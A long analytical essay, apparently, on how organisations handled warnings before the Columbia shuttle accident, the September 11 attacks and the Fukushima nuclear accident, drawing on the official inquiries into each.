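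The team's analysis of the foam strike was poor. A Boeing engineer had used a program called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. Engineers had tested Crater with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted the result because the program usually overestimated damage from small pieces and ignored the tile's tougher lower layer. For the carbon panels, the team used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and in one of the team's possible trajectories the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The team discounted this result too, because foam is less dense than ice.

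On 24 January Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support, summarised these findings aloud for Ham's team. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but said that the analysis showed no burn-through. Ham asked more than once whether the damage meant only repairs after landing, and he agreed. Nobody asked a technical question about the analysis, and the official minutes left out the whole discussion. The night before, a flight director had told Columbia's commander and pilot that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

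Besides the three requests, the board counted eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. Rocha asked on 19 January whether the crew would inspect the wing and got no answer. An astronaut had filmed the discarded tank, but nobody asked him whether he had more footage. NASA and imaging agency staff discussed the strike at an unrelated meeting and did nothing further. The count also includes Hale's cancelled call to the military and the Mission Control offer. Two safety officials heard about the imagery request and took no action. One of them, O'Connor, left the decision to the shuttle's managers, although he did not report to them. On 29 January, headquarters accepted an offer of military pictures but gave them low priority, and nobody took any.

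### Whether pictures would have helped

At the board's request, NASA studied what it could have done had it known about the hole. Crews could have rushed the shuttle Atlantis to the launch pad by 10 February. Columbia's astronauts could have stretched their supplies until about 15 February, when the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin air would have run out. That would have left Atlantis five days to reach them. NASA judged the plan challenging but feasible. It depended on nothing going wrong, and Atlantis would have faced the same danger from foam. Repairing the wing in orbit, with scraps of metal and a bag of frozen water, looked much riskier.

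The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that the rescue would have required managers to be certain of catastrophic damage before 22 January, the seventh day of the flight. Five of the eight missed opportunities it listed fell on or after that day, as did Rocha's unsent email. Rocha had written to Shack on 21 January. Page's request of 17 January therefore had the best chance of saving the crew, though Page asked for a better view and did not predict a disaster.

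The engineers' written worries concerned mainly the tiles and the landing-gear door, but the foam did the fatal damage elsewhere. Two engineers, one at NASA's Langley centre in Virginia and one in Houston, exchanged emails about landing with burst tyres. The emails looked like predictions once reporters had them, but the Langley engineer said afterwards that he had been working through hypothetical cases. The requests for pictures didn't depend on a correct theory, because pictures would have taken little effort to obtain and might have revealed damage almost anywhere under the wing. Managers dropped the requests partly because they believed, without testing the idea, that no rescue was possible.

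### The Challenger report as a warning

Sally Ride served on both the Rogers Commission and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. She remarked on the "echoes" of Challenger in Columbia, and the board devoted a chapter to comparing the two accidents. It found that before both, NASA had gradually come to accept damage and had required worried engineers to prove the danger. NASA had also told both crews that there was no problem.

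In the comparison with Challenger, the Rogers Commission's findings became a warning that NASA had received in 1986. Other reviewers had also given NASA parts of this warning. A year before Challenger, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel told the agency to stop treating the shuttle as "operational", meaning that engineers understood its behaviour well enough for routine service. The Augustine Committee, a review of the space programme, made the same criticism in 1990, as did the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team, a group of outside experts led by Harry McDonald, in 1999.

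These reviewers had described a way of thinking and had not predicted that foam would destroy an orbiter, so their warnings are weak evidence that anyone should have foreseen this accident. They are much better evidence that NASA's leaders knew about the organisation's weaknesses, and the board used them that way. It concluded that "history is cause" and gave organisational causes as much weight as the foam. It also assigned responsibility to the White House and Congress, which had imposed tight budgets and ambitious schedules on the agency.

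The board's explanation relied heavily on Diane Vaughan's concept of the normalization of deviance, and Vaughan joined the board's staff and helped write the comparison with Challenger. The parallels warrant some caution, because anyone applying a theory based on Challenger was likely to see similarities to it. The cases also differed in that Thiokol's engineers opposed the Challenger launch to the end, whereas Columbia's engineers asked for information and then endorsed a reassuring analysis.

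### Did the reforms fail or fade?

The board gave two accounts of what happened to the changes made after Challenger. It wrote that NASA had never fixed the causes of the institutional failure, and also that managers had undone the changes over time. The first account implies that NASA needed different reforms, while the second implies that it needed a way to keep its reforms in place.

The argument that the lessons of Challenger faded starts with the second flight after the accident, in December 1988. Debris from a booster hit Atlantis, and Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robot arm as soon as it learned of the strike. One tile was gone, and the commander later said that a thick aluminium plate beneath it may have prevented a burn-through. In 2003, managers declined to have Columbia inspected after a comparable strike. Between the two flights,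 NASA had cut its safety staff, handed more work to contractors and lost some of its ability to oversee them. The board found that one person held at least three safety posts.

By 2002 NASA had also promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, which would take ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought schedule pressure had probably influenced the decision to keep flying after STS-112, because a long delay would have kept a space station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit and made the Node 2 date impossible to meet.

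But NASA began accepting foam loss too early for these pressures to explain all of it. By 1990, when the reforms were only a few years old, officials were calling foam a "turnaround" issue, meaning a matter of repairs between flights. In March 1992 they launched a shuttle before resolving the foam loss on the previous flight. One reform may have made matters worse. After Challenger, NASA began to label familiar problems "in-family" so that engineers could concentrate on unfamiliar ones, and foam loss came to be treated as familiar. The agency also had no procedure for revising a hazard analysis when anomalies occurred.

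The reforms seem to have failed in different ways. The safety organisation weakened as it lost staff and independence, while the rules for judging repeated damage had never worked properly, and more money for safety would not necessarily have fixed them.

### Evidence given in confidence

Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, borrowed a practice from military safety investigations. Witnesses could speak privately on the promise that the board would not publish their statements or pass them on for use in discipline. The board reported that a substantial number of people connected with the shuttle spoke frankly under this arrangement.

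The benefit of taking testimony in private is clearest in the account of schedule pressure. Senior NASA managers denied undue pressure to meet the Node 2 date, while employees described it in detail. The board believed the employees and quoted several of them anonymously. Staff who had been afraid of ridicule during the flight would probably have said less in public, with their managers listening.

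Because the board had promised to keep witness statements private, outsiders could not test them, and nobody could use them to hold a particular person responsible. Individual responsibility had to rest largely on emails, logs and meeting transcripts, which the board published with names attached. Ham appears in these repeatedly. The officials who created the pressure on her left far fewer records, so readers could easily conclude that she was more to blame than they were.

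The board insisted that individuals remained accountable but recommended no punishments, and no one was prosecuted. It also warned that replacing people would not solve NASA's problems, but NASA had already begun replacing managers. Dittemore announced his departure in April 2003, and in July the agency moved Ham, Austin and Ralph Roe, who had run shuttle vehicle engineering, to other posts.

### Return to flight

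The board made 29 recommendations and wanted 15 of them carried out before another launch. NASA appointed a Return to Flight Task Group, led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to check its progress. In June 2005 the group found that NASA had met 12 of the 15. The other three were the most closely tied to the physical cause of the accident: stopping the tank from shedding debris, toughening the orbiter against impacts, and developing a way to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit. NASA had made progress on all three and decided to fly. Seven members of the group added a separate statement criticising the agency's leadership and the rigour of its work.

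The next shuttle mission, STS-114, launched on 26 July 2005. NASA had removed the foam ramps from the bipod fittings, but a piece of foam weighing about a pound came off another part of the tank. It missed the orbiter. This time cameras recorded the loss, the crew inspected the heat shield, and NASA halted launches for almost a year while it removed the ramp that had shed the foam.

NASA also opened an Engineering and Safety Center at Langley in 2003, so that outside engineers could test the shuttle programme's technical judgements. The center's first director was Roe, who had said during Columbia's flight that military pictures were not needed.

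In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced that the shuttle would retire once the space station was complete. The shuttle fleet made 22 more flights after Columbia, all of which landed safely, the last in July 2011. Foam kept coming off the tank during these flights, though in smaller amounts.

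## The September 11 attacks: many warnings, few of them specific

On 11 September 2001, 19 men from al-Qaeda, the Islamist network that Usama Bin Ladin ran from Afghanistan, hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died.

The 9/11 Commission had to search the files of many agencies, whereas investigators of each shuttle accident could trace one faulty component through the files of one agency and its contractors. The commission found many warnings. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House under Presidents Clinton and Bush, told it there had been tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of reports of terrorist threats. He thought a warning about suicide hijackers would have looked like one more speculative theory.

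Some warnings were strategic, issued by people who expected an attack but did not know where or how it would come. Others were tactical and concerned particular suspects or methods. A third group dealt with weaknesses in the government and proposed remedies.

### Warnings that an attack was coming

CIA analysts put much of their strategic warning into the President's Daily Brief, a digest of six to eight short articles for the president and a handful of senior officials. According to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, more than 40 of these articles between 20 January and 10 September 2001 concerned Bin Ladin. In late June, officials warned in an advisory that "spectacular" attacks were highly probable in the near term. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, later said "the system was blinking red".

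The government responded mostly overseas, where nearly all the reports placed the danger. US Central Command put troops in six countries on the highest alert, warships left port in Bahrain, and the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen. American and foreign services carried out operations against al-Qaeda cells in a campaign involving 20 countries.

Domestic officials received much vaguer instructions. On 2 July the FBI urged federal agencies and local police to "exercise extreme vigilance", but it said it had no information about a credible threat inside the United States and did not suggest what to do. Three days later Clarke's interagency group called in the immigration service, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and other domestic agencies for a CIA briefing. Those present understood they could not send warnings to their field offices. The immigration representative asked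 for a summary she could pass on but never received one.

Much of the reporting led nowhere. On 24 May alone, officials had to consider alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and an anonymous tip about a cell in Canada. They braced for an attack on the Fourth of July, but none came. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, questioned whether Bin Ladin was just studying American reactions. In July, the reports gave more reason to fear an attack in Saudi Arabia than in New York. Even afterwards, the 9/11 Commission could not be certain that the summer's reports had concerned the September 11 plot.

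Clarke's own memos were more demanding. Five days after Bush took office, he wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that cabinet-level officials "urgently" needed to review policy on al-Qaeda. The 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* (2004) recounts that he wanted them to decide whether the network was "a first order threat". He also wanted decisions on covert aid to Afghan opponents of the Taliban, who were sheltering Bin Ladin, and on a response to the October 2000 bombing of the destroyer USS Cole, which had killed 17 sailors. The cabinet-level committee did not meet on al-Qaeda until 4 September 2001. That day Clarke sent Rice another note, asking officials to imagine that al-Qaeda had killed hundreds of Americans and to consider what they would then wish they had done.

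Clarke accepted that the advice in his seemingly prophetic note would not have prevented the attacks, even if the government had followed it at once. Most of the measures he proposed were for Afghanistan, and the hijackers were already in the United States.

Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered on 6 August with the best-known warning of the summer, an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th briefing item that year on Bin Ladin or al-Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack inside the country. Two of the analysts who prepared it wanted to convey that the danger was current and serious.

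Most of the text, however, recounted Bin Ladin's statements and plots from 1997 to 1999. It included a 1998 report, which analysts could not confirm, that he wanted to hijack an aircraft to win the release of prisoners. Only the last two paragraphs dealt with recent events. The FBI had noticed suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks", including surveillance of federal buildings in New York. It was conducting about 70 investigations that it considered related to Bin Ladin. The FBI and CIA were also looking into a call to an American embassy in May about a planned attack with explosives. The text contained no date or target for an attack and no request for a decision.

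Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he found the 70 investigations heartening. The CIA had repeated the FBI's figure, and nobody checked its basis. The next day a wider group of officials received a version with the same title that left out the hijackings, the surveillance, the embassy call and the investigations. Clarke's group did not meet to discuss the article. The commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers again discussed a possible al-Qaeda attack inside the United States before 11 September.

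### Warnings about people and methods

An FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, came closer to the method of the attacks. In July 2001 he wrote to headquarters and to two colleagues in New York about the "possibility of a coordinated effort by Usama Bin Ladin" to send students to American flight schools. He had noticed how many people of interest to investigators were attending such schools in Arizona. He asked headquarters to list the country's flight schools, contact them, discuss his theory with the intelligence agencies, and seek authority to obtain visa information on flight school applicants.

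Headquarters did none of this. The managers he had addressed the memo to did not see it until after the attacks, and the New York office took no action. But the agent was worried about bombs on aircraft and had not thought of suicide pilots. The 9/11 Commission concluded that acting promptly on his requests would not have uncovered the plot, though it might have made the FBI take its next case more seriously.

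That case began on 15 August, when agents in Minneapolis opened an investigation of Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who had little knowledge of flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The immigration service detained him for overstaying his visa. The case agent suspected him of planning to hijack a plane and wanted to search his laptop. A warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required evidence that Moussaoui was acting for a foreign power, and headquarters decided that a link to a Chechen rebel leader was not enough. When a headquarters agent complained that the field office was trying to get people "spun up", a Minneapolis supervisor replied that this was his intent and that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center.

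His remark proved accurate, but he made it in conversation, to win an argument about a warrant. A CIA cable sent to London and Paris on 24 August is a better documented warning. It described Moussaoui as a possible "suicide hijacker". On 4 September the FBI told the FAA and other agencies about the arrest but left out the case agent's belief that Moussaoui meant to hijack a plane. Tenet had heard about the case on 23 August, in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded it as the FBI's business and did not raise it at the White House. Thomas Pickard, the FBI's acting director, did not hear about the case until 11 September.

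Two of the men who hijacked the plane that hit the Pentagon had been in the CIA's files for more than a year and a half. By March 2000 the agency had received word that Khalid al Mihdhar held an American visa and that Nawaf al Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not tell the FBI or put either man on the State Department's watchlist. An FBI analyst working at the CIA connected these reports in August 2001. On 28 August the FBI's New York office received a request to find Mihdhar, marked "Routine", which allowed it 30 days. It gave the job to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. A more experienced criminal investigator wanted to join the search, but a colleague told him, wrongly, that the rules separating intelligence from criminal work kept him out. He wrote back that "someday someone will die" and that the public would not understand.

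The 9/11 Commission listed ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot, seven of which concerned the handling of Mihdhar, Hazmi and their associates. The list does not include the now-famous August brief or Phoenix memo, so the commission evidently saw better chances elsewhere. It also found that nobody working on the individual cases had connected them to the threat reports that were alarming senior officials. Bush received general warnings that did not call for any specific action, while requests about flight schools, a laptop and a wanted man went no higher than the middle ranks of the FBI.

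### Warnings about the government itself

A commission on national security, chaired by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, made a more concrete recommendation than most of the threat reports did. In September 1999 it predicted that Americans would probably die in attacks on their own soil, possibly in large numbers. In early 2001 it urged the president and Congress to combine the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Federal Emergency Management Agency in a National Homeland Security Agency. In May Bush instead asked Vice President Dick Cheney to lead a review of preparations for an attack with weapons of mass destruction. According to the 9/11 Commission, Cheney's task force was only getting under way when the attacks came.

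In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart examined 12 unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before the attacks. The studies contained more than 500 recommendations, of which 340 concerned the intelligence agencies. By September 2001, the government had fully carried out 35 of those 340 and taken no action on 268, or 79%.

A count like this weights trivial and vital proposals equally. Without a comparable figure for other fields, it is hard to tell whether 79% is unusually bad, and nobody can show that the missing reforms would have stopped the hijackers. But Zegart also found that the same faults appeared in study after study, including the agencies' failure to work as a single system. The threat reports of 2001 fit Wohlstetter's picture of signals lost in noise, but the ignored studies look more like Barry Turner's incubation period,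 because their readers had years to consider a problem that nobody was trying to hide.

### The millennium alert

Twenty-one months before the attacks, warnings did mobilise these agencies. On 30 November 1999 Jordanian intelligence overheard an associate of Bin Ladin say that the time for training was over. Police arrested 16 people, who had planned to attack a hotel and other tourist sites. On 14 December customs officers in Washington state caught an Algerian, Ahmed Ressam, with explosives he planned to use at Los Angeles airport. Clarke's group began to meet daily, and the FBI requested an unprecedented number of wiretaps. Local police departments and airport managers received a kind of threat information they had not seen before.

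The 9/11 Commission gave two reasons why this did not happen again in 2001. In December 1999 people were already on edge because many expected computers to fail at the turn of the millennium. The commission considered it at least as important that the information was public then. Ressam's arrest led the television news for a week, and worried citizens swamped FBI offices with calls. In the summer of 2001 nearly all the alarming material was secret.

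The commission's evidence suggests that pressure from senior officials was another reason. Samuel Berger, Rice's predecessor, recalled that a cabinet-level committee met constantly during the December 1999 alert, and that the FBI found it hard to withhold information in front of its members. In 2001 the same committee did not discuss al-Qaeda until a week before the attacks. Publicity and pressure from senior officials were both present in December 1999, so the episode cannot show which mattered more.

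The millennium alert is also weak evidence that putting a government on alert helps it catch terrorists. The inspector who picked out Ressam credited her training and experience, and the 9/11 Commission concluded that the national alert appeared to have played no part in his detention. On 3 January 2000 al-Qaeda tried to blow up an American warship in Yemen. The attack failed only because the boat carrying the explosives sank, and the attempt went unnoticed. Five days later Mihdhar and Hazmi flew from Kuala Lumpur to Bangkok, where the CIA lost them, and on 15 January they landed in Los Angeles. CIA managers reckoned that the alert had used up their counterterrorism centre's funds for the whole fiscal year.

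In December 1999, officials also had suspects in custody and a car full of explosives, which was stronger evidence than anything in the documents from the summer of 2001. Moussaoui's arrest might have served the same purpose in 2001. The 9/11 Commission thought publicity about the arrest and a possible hijacking might have derailed the plot.

### How the August brief became public

In May 2002, journalists revealed that the August brief existed. The White House described its contents as historical, and Rice told reporters that nobody could have predicted that hijackers would use an airliner as a missile.

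According to an account in The New York Review of Books, the 9/11 Commission existed largely because relatives of the dead had campaigned for it, against resistance in Congress and from Bush. The White House then withheld documents and tried to keep Rice from testifying in public. The commissioners responded by holding public hearings, issuing 17 interim staff reports and discussing the investigation on television. They believed that this pressure helped them obtain sensitive papers. Their access to the Daily Briefs was unprecedented.

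In March 2004 Clarke testified that the Bush administration had treated terrorism as an important issue but not an urgent one. Within a week the White House dropped its objection to Rice testifying under oath, and she did so on 8 April. Richard Ben-Veniste, a Democratic commissioner, asked her for the title of the August brief. She gave it and insisted that the brief contained historical information. The White House released the text two days later.

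The New York Review of Books said Ben-Veniste's question had exposed the White House's description of the briefing as a fiction. The briefing's text supports a milder criticism, since only its last two paragraphs were about current events. People who followed the hearing also learned the title, which was the most alarming part, before they could read the rest.

Rice's 2002 claim is harder to defend. In August 1999 the FAA's own analysts had listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among al-Qaeda's options, although they thought it unlikely because it would leave no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the possibility was "imaginable, and imagined". But the August 2001 brief did not mention it.

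### Who took the blame

In July 2004 the commission attributed the attacks to failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and held no individual responsible. Its chairman, Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey, said the failures "took place over many years and administrations" (*Los Angeles Times*, *9/11 Report Assails Failures*). The evidence largely supports him. The mistakes over Mihdhar and Hazmi alone ran from January 2000 to August 2001, under two presidents and in two agencies.

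The commissioners also had tactical reasons to avoid explicit blame. Five Republicans and five Democrats were trying to agree on a report during a presidential election. Kean and his vice chairman, Lee Hamilton, had both said earlier that year that the attacks might have been preventable, but backed away after an angry reaction from the administration. According to The New York Review of Books, commissioners who shared that view knew it could not win unanimous agreement. They also expected that if they blamed Bush explicitly, the White House would focus on discrediting the report. Relatives of the dead complained that nobody at the CIA or any other agency had lost a job or even been reprimanded.

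The CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, did examine individuals, because the House and Senate intelligence committees, which had held a joint inquiry into the attacks in 2002, asked him whether anyone at the agency deserved punishment or reward. Helgerson reported in June 2005 that he had found no "silver bullet" that would have stopped the plot. But 50 to 60 people at the CIA had read at least one cable about the travels of Mihdhar and Hazmi, and the agency still had not put the men on the watchlist in time. He recommended that the director convene accountability boards to judge the performance of several officials, including Tenet.

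Helgerson's case against Tenet drew on Tenet's own warning. In December 1998 Tenet had written to senior colleagues, "We are at war," and said he wanted no resources or people spared. According to the 9/11 Commission, the memo reached only a handful of people. The head of the National Security Agency thought it applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for everyone else. Helgerson criticised Tenet for not following it with a comprehensive plan. Roger Boisjoly's memo had helped to vindicate him after Challenger, but he had no authority over the launch. Tenet ran the intelligence community, so his memo was evidence that he had understood the danger and had not done enough about it.

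Tenet's successor, Porter Goss, refused in October 2005 to convene the boards. He argued that singling out officers would discourage others from taking risks. Goss had co-chaired the joint inquiry that requested the review. By then Bush had awarded Tenet the Presidential Medal of Freedom. The public saw a summary of Helgerson's report only in August 2007, after Congress passed a law requiring its release.

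### Reforms that were already on paper

The Department of Homeland Security grew out of the Hart-Rudman proposal, not from the work of the 9/11 Commission. Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill with a similar plan in October 2001. Bush resisted the idea for months, then announced a larger version on 6 June 2002, the day Coleen Rowley, an FBI lawyer from Minneapolis, told a Senate committee about headquarters' handling of the Moussaoui case. He signed the department into law that November, two days before he signed the law creating the commission. The new department absorbed all or part of 22 agencies.

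The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which Bush signed on 17 December 2004, followed the commission's report much more directly. It created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the separate agencies and gave the National Counterterrorism Center a basis in law. But several advisory panels had endorsed a single intelligence chief over the previous decade, the *Los Angeles Times* noted, and the joint inquiry had made it a top recommendation. The commission and the relatives supplied the political pressure, and Congress acted within five months of the report. The Defense Department's allies in Congress preserved much of its control over its own intelligence agencies.

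In response to one of the tactical warnings, a smaller provision of the act let the FBI seek a foreign-intelligence warrant against a foreigner suspected of international terrorism without evidence of a link to a foreign power. The provision became known as the "Moussaoui fix", although Moussaoui did have such a link. British intelligence learned two days after the attacks that he had attended an al-Qaeda training camp.

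Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, objected that the commission's main recommendations did not follow from its findings. In "The 9/11 Report: A Dissent", a review for the *New York Times* in August 2004, he praised the commission's narrative but thought it showed mainly how hard it is to act against a kind of attack that has never happened before. He thought agencies could correct the particular mistakes it described without a reorganisation. He also feared that centralised intelligence would give the president a narrower range of views.

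The 9/11 Commission had set out its reasoning a month earlier in *How to Do It?* (2004), its chapter on reorganising the government. It argued that complaints about "information sharing" and "connecting the dots" described symptoms. The underlying problem in each of its examples was that nobody was in charge of the whole case, with the power to draw on any agency's intelligence, assign tasks and track progress. The commission illustrated its proposed centre with an invented case in which the National Security Agency discovers that a suspected terrorist is travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. The centre would work out who he was, then assign tasks to the CIA, the border authorities and the FBI.

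The invented case closely resembles Mihdhar's and answers Posner well on the counterterrorism centre. The argument for a national director is weaker. The commission introduced that proposal in a discussion of intelligence in general, not terrorism, and the director's powers would have made little obvious difference to most of the ten missed opportunities. The commission's best evidence for a director was the fate of Tenet's 1998 memo, which showed how little he could direct the agencies outside the CIA.

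The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Observations on the "9/11 Commission Report"* (2004) similarly criticised the commission for drawing general lessons from a single case, arguing that procedures based on past attacks often fail against new ones. The columnist Georgie Anne Geyer, in *Intelligence*, found no real recommendation about the failure of imagination. Her complaint is only partly fair, because the commission had described a routine in which analysts think up possible attacks, list the signs of preparation, look for those signs and plan defences. It also wanted the new centre to provide warning.

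In November 2009 a Nigerian banker told American embassy officials that he feared extremists in Yemen had influenced his son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab. His report reached the National Counterterrorism Center, whose analysts also had access to separate intelligence about a plot in Yemen, but nobody connected the two. On 25 December Abdulmutallab boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. The bomb failed to detonate properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him. The Senate intelligence committee identified 14 points of failure in the case, several of them at the centre.

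## Fukushima, 2011: one tsunami forecast judged by inquiries and by courts

The arguments over the Fukushima nuclear accident have centred on a single forecast of a large tsunami, whereas the 9/11 Commission had thousands of threat reports to sift. The plant's owner had held the forecast since 2008. Two official inquiries and a series of courts have reached different judgments on what the company and the government should have done about it.

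On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami more than 15 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The water disabled most of the emergency generators and the wiring that distributed their power, so workers could no longer cool the reactors properly. Three reactor cores melted, hydrogen explosions wrecked three buildings, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

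### The evaluation and the calculation

In July 2002 a panel of seismologists advising the Japanese government published a long-term evaluation of earthquakes off the country's north-eastern coast. The evaluation, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価について* (2002), covered an 800-kilometre zone along the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under the plate carrying Japan's main island. Part of it dealt with tsunami earthquakes, in which the fault slips unusually slowly, so people on shore may feel little shaking before a large wave arrives.

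The panel counted three tsunami earthquakes along the trench in about 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, the last of which killed some 22,000 people. Two struck off Sanriku, well north of Fukushima, and one off Boso, near Tokyo. The panel found no proof that such earthquakes were confined to one place, and the plate boundary had the same structure along the whole trench. It concluded that the next one could occur anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima, where none was on record.

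Three earthquakes in 400 years is an average of one about every 133 years. The panel assumed that the chance is the same every year, however long ago the last one struck (a Poisson process). This makes the probability of at least one in the next 30 years 1 − e^(−30/133), or about 20%. A single earthquake would break about 200 of the 800 kilometres, so for any one stretch, such as the sea off Fukushima, the average interval was about 530 years and the 30-year probability about 6%.

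The panel warned that it had data on too few past earthquakes, and that anyone planning disaster prevention should allow for errors in its figures. It also acknowledged that some researchers placed the 1677 earthquake closer to land, outside the zone. Without that earthquake, the list shrinks to two and the 20% falls to about 14%. But even 6% was high for a nuclear plant. Once in 530 years is about 19 times as often as once in 10,000 years, the limit that the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers had proposed for severe core damage at existing reactors. Not every such earthquake would have flooded the plant, but the rate could have been several times lower and still exceeded that limit.

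The plant's defences were instead based on records of past tsunamis. When the government licensed its reactors, between 1966 and 1972, it assumed a maximum tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that a wave from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. In February 2002, five months before the seismologists' evaluation, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for nuclear plants. It used only past tsunamis whose heights were fairly reliably recorded, according to the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) by the cabinet-established Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations. TEPCO used the method to raise its assumption to 5.7 metres, and later to 6.1. TEPCO says the method became standard at Japanese nuclear plants.

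In 2008 TEPCO staff used the seismologists' evaluation to estimate tsunami heights at Fukushima Daiichi. They took a model of the fault behind the 1896 earthquake and moved it from Sanriku to the sea off Fukushima. The model produced heights of between 8.4 and 15.7 metres, as Japan Press (2011) reported after TEPCO disclosed the figures. The buildings of the four reactors that were later wrecked stood 10 metres above sea level, and their seawater cooling pumps stood at about 4 metres.

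### A request for more study

In June 2008 staff reported the result to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. He approved a plan to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review its method, according to *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), an account of a TEPCO press conference held after the accident. Ichiro Takekuro, the executive in charge of nuclear plants, also learned of the result by June 2010 at the latest, but TEPCO's board never discussed it.

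According to the government's committee, TEPCO's reason was that the figure of more than 15 metres was hypothetical, because staff had obtained it by assuming that an earthquake known from one place happened in another. That was true, but the seismologists' central claim was that such an earthquake could happen elsewhere. TEPCO was in effect rejecting their evaluation, or at least suspending judgement on it, without having shown it was wrong.

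Asking experts for a second opinion was not unreasonable, given how little data the seismologists had. But Muto referred the question to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose method had produced the lower figure, and TEPCO took no interim precautions while it waited. In a later edition of the method, the Society states that users are responsible for any damage that results from using it. TEPCO was also slow with a wider safety review. After the government revised its earthquake guidelines for nuclear plants in 2006, the regulator told companies to check their reactors against them by June 2009, but TEPCO decided on its own to postpone this until January 2016.

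TEPCO told its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), about the 15.7-metre result on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It could hardly have done anything useful by then, so the report matters less as a warning than as evidence of how long TEPCO had kept the figure to itself.

### The tsunami of 869

NISA had received another warning a year and a half earlier. In 869 the Jogan tsunami had flooded the plains around Sendai, north of Fukushima, and left sand deposits that geologists could still trace. In 2008 the seismologist Kenji Satake and two colleagues published possible models of the earthquake that caused the tsunami. TEPCO used one of these models to calculate a wave of more than 9 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. It gave NISA results of its new tsunami calculations in August and September 2009, and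 the agency asked for no specific measures.

A 9-metre wave would not have reached the reactor buildings, but it would have flooded the ground where the seawater pumps stood. TEPCO objected that Satake's team had not settled on a final model of the earthquake, but it did survey the coast for sand left by the tsunami. According to a TEPCO timeline (2011), it found none in the southern part of Fukushima Prefecture. It submitted the results to a scientific society in early 2011. The survey was real research, but a lack of sand at the sampled sites could not prove that no wave had reached them.

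The Jogan research matters because it did not depend on the 2002 evaluation. The scientists behind the evaluation reasoned from the structure of the trench and three earthquakes, while the Jogan researchers studied sand in the soil. Both groups' findings pointed to a tsunami well above 6.1 metres, which makes it difficult to treat the 15.7-metre figure as an isolated result.

The 2011 earthquake did not match either forecast. The 2002 panel had expected a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 near the trench. The actual earthquake was the largest ever observed in Japan and ruptured several zones that the panel had treated separately, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価（第二版）について* (2011). The close agreement between TEPCO's 15.7 metres and the height of the actual wave is therefore partly a coincidence. After the disaster, the panel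 raised the 30-year probability of a large tsunami from 20% to 30%, according to The Japan Times' *Tsunami probability raised to 30* (2011), which is roughly the increase that would come from adding a fourth earthquake to a list of three.

### Two inquiries

Japan's parliament, the Diet, created its own investigation by law in October 2011. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), usually called NAIIC, was the first independent commission of its kind in the country's constitutional history. It interviewed 1,167 people, streamed all but one of its meetings live online, and could ask the Diet to use its powers to obtain documents. NISA handed over some evidence only after several requests had failed and the commission invoked its legal right to it. This evidence showed that NISA had told power companies they did not have to plan for a total loss of electricity,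 then asked them to write the justification.

NAIIC called the accident "manmade" and said its direct causes had all been foreseeable. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, and that losing the seawater pumps could damage the reactor cores. Researchers had warned repeatedly that tsunamis might exceed what the plant was designed to withstand. The commission saw the response to the forecast as part of a long pattern of delay. It accused TEPCO of stalling with alternative studies and lobbying, partly because new safety rules might have interrupted its operations and weakened its position in lawsuits.

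The commission also said that a well-run company prepares for any risk whose probability is undeniable, even if scientists have not confirmed the details, and that TEPCO should have done so. By that standard, the 2002 evaluation gave TEPCO more than enough reason to prepare.

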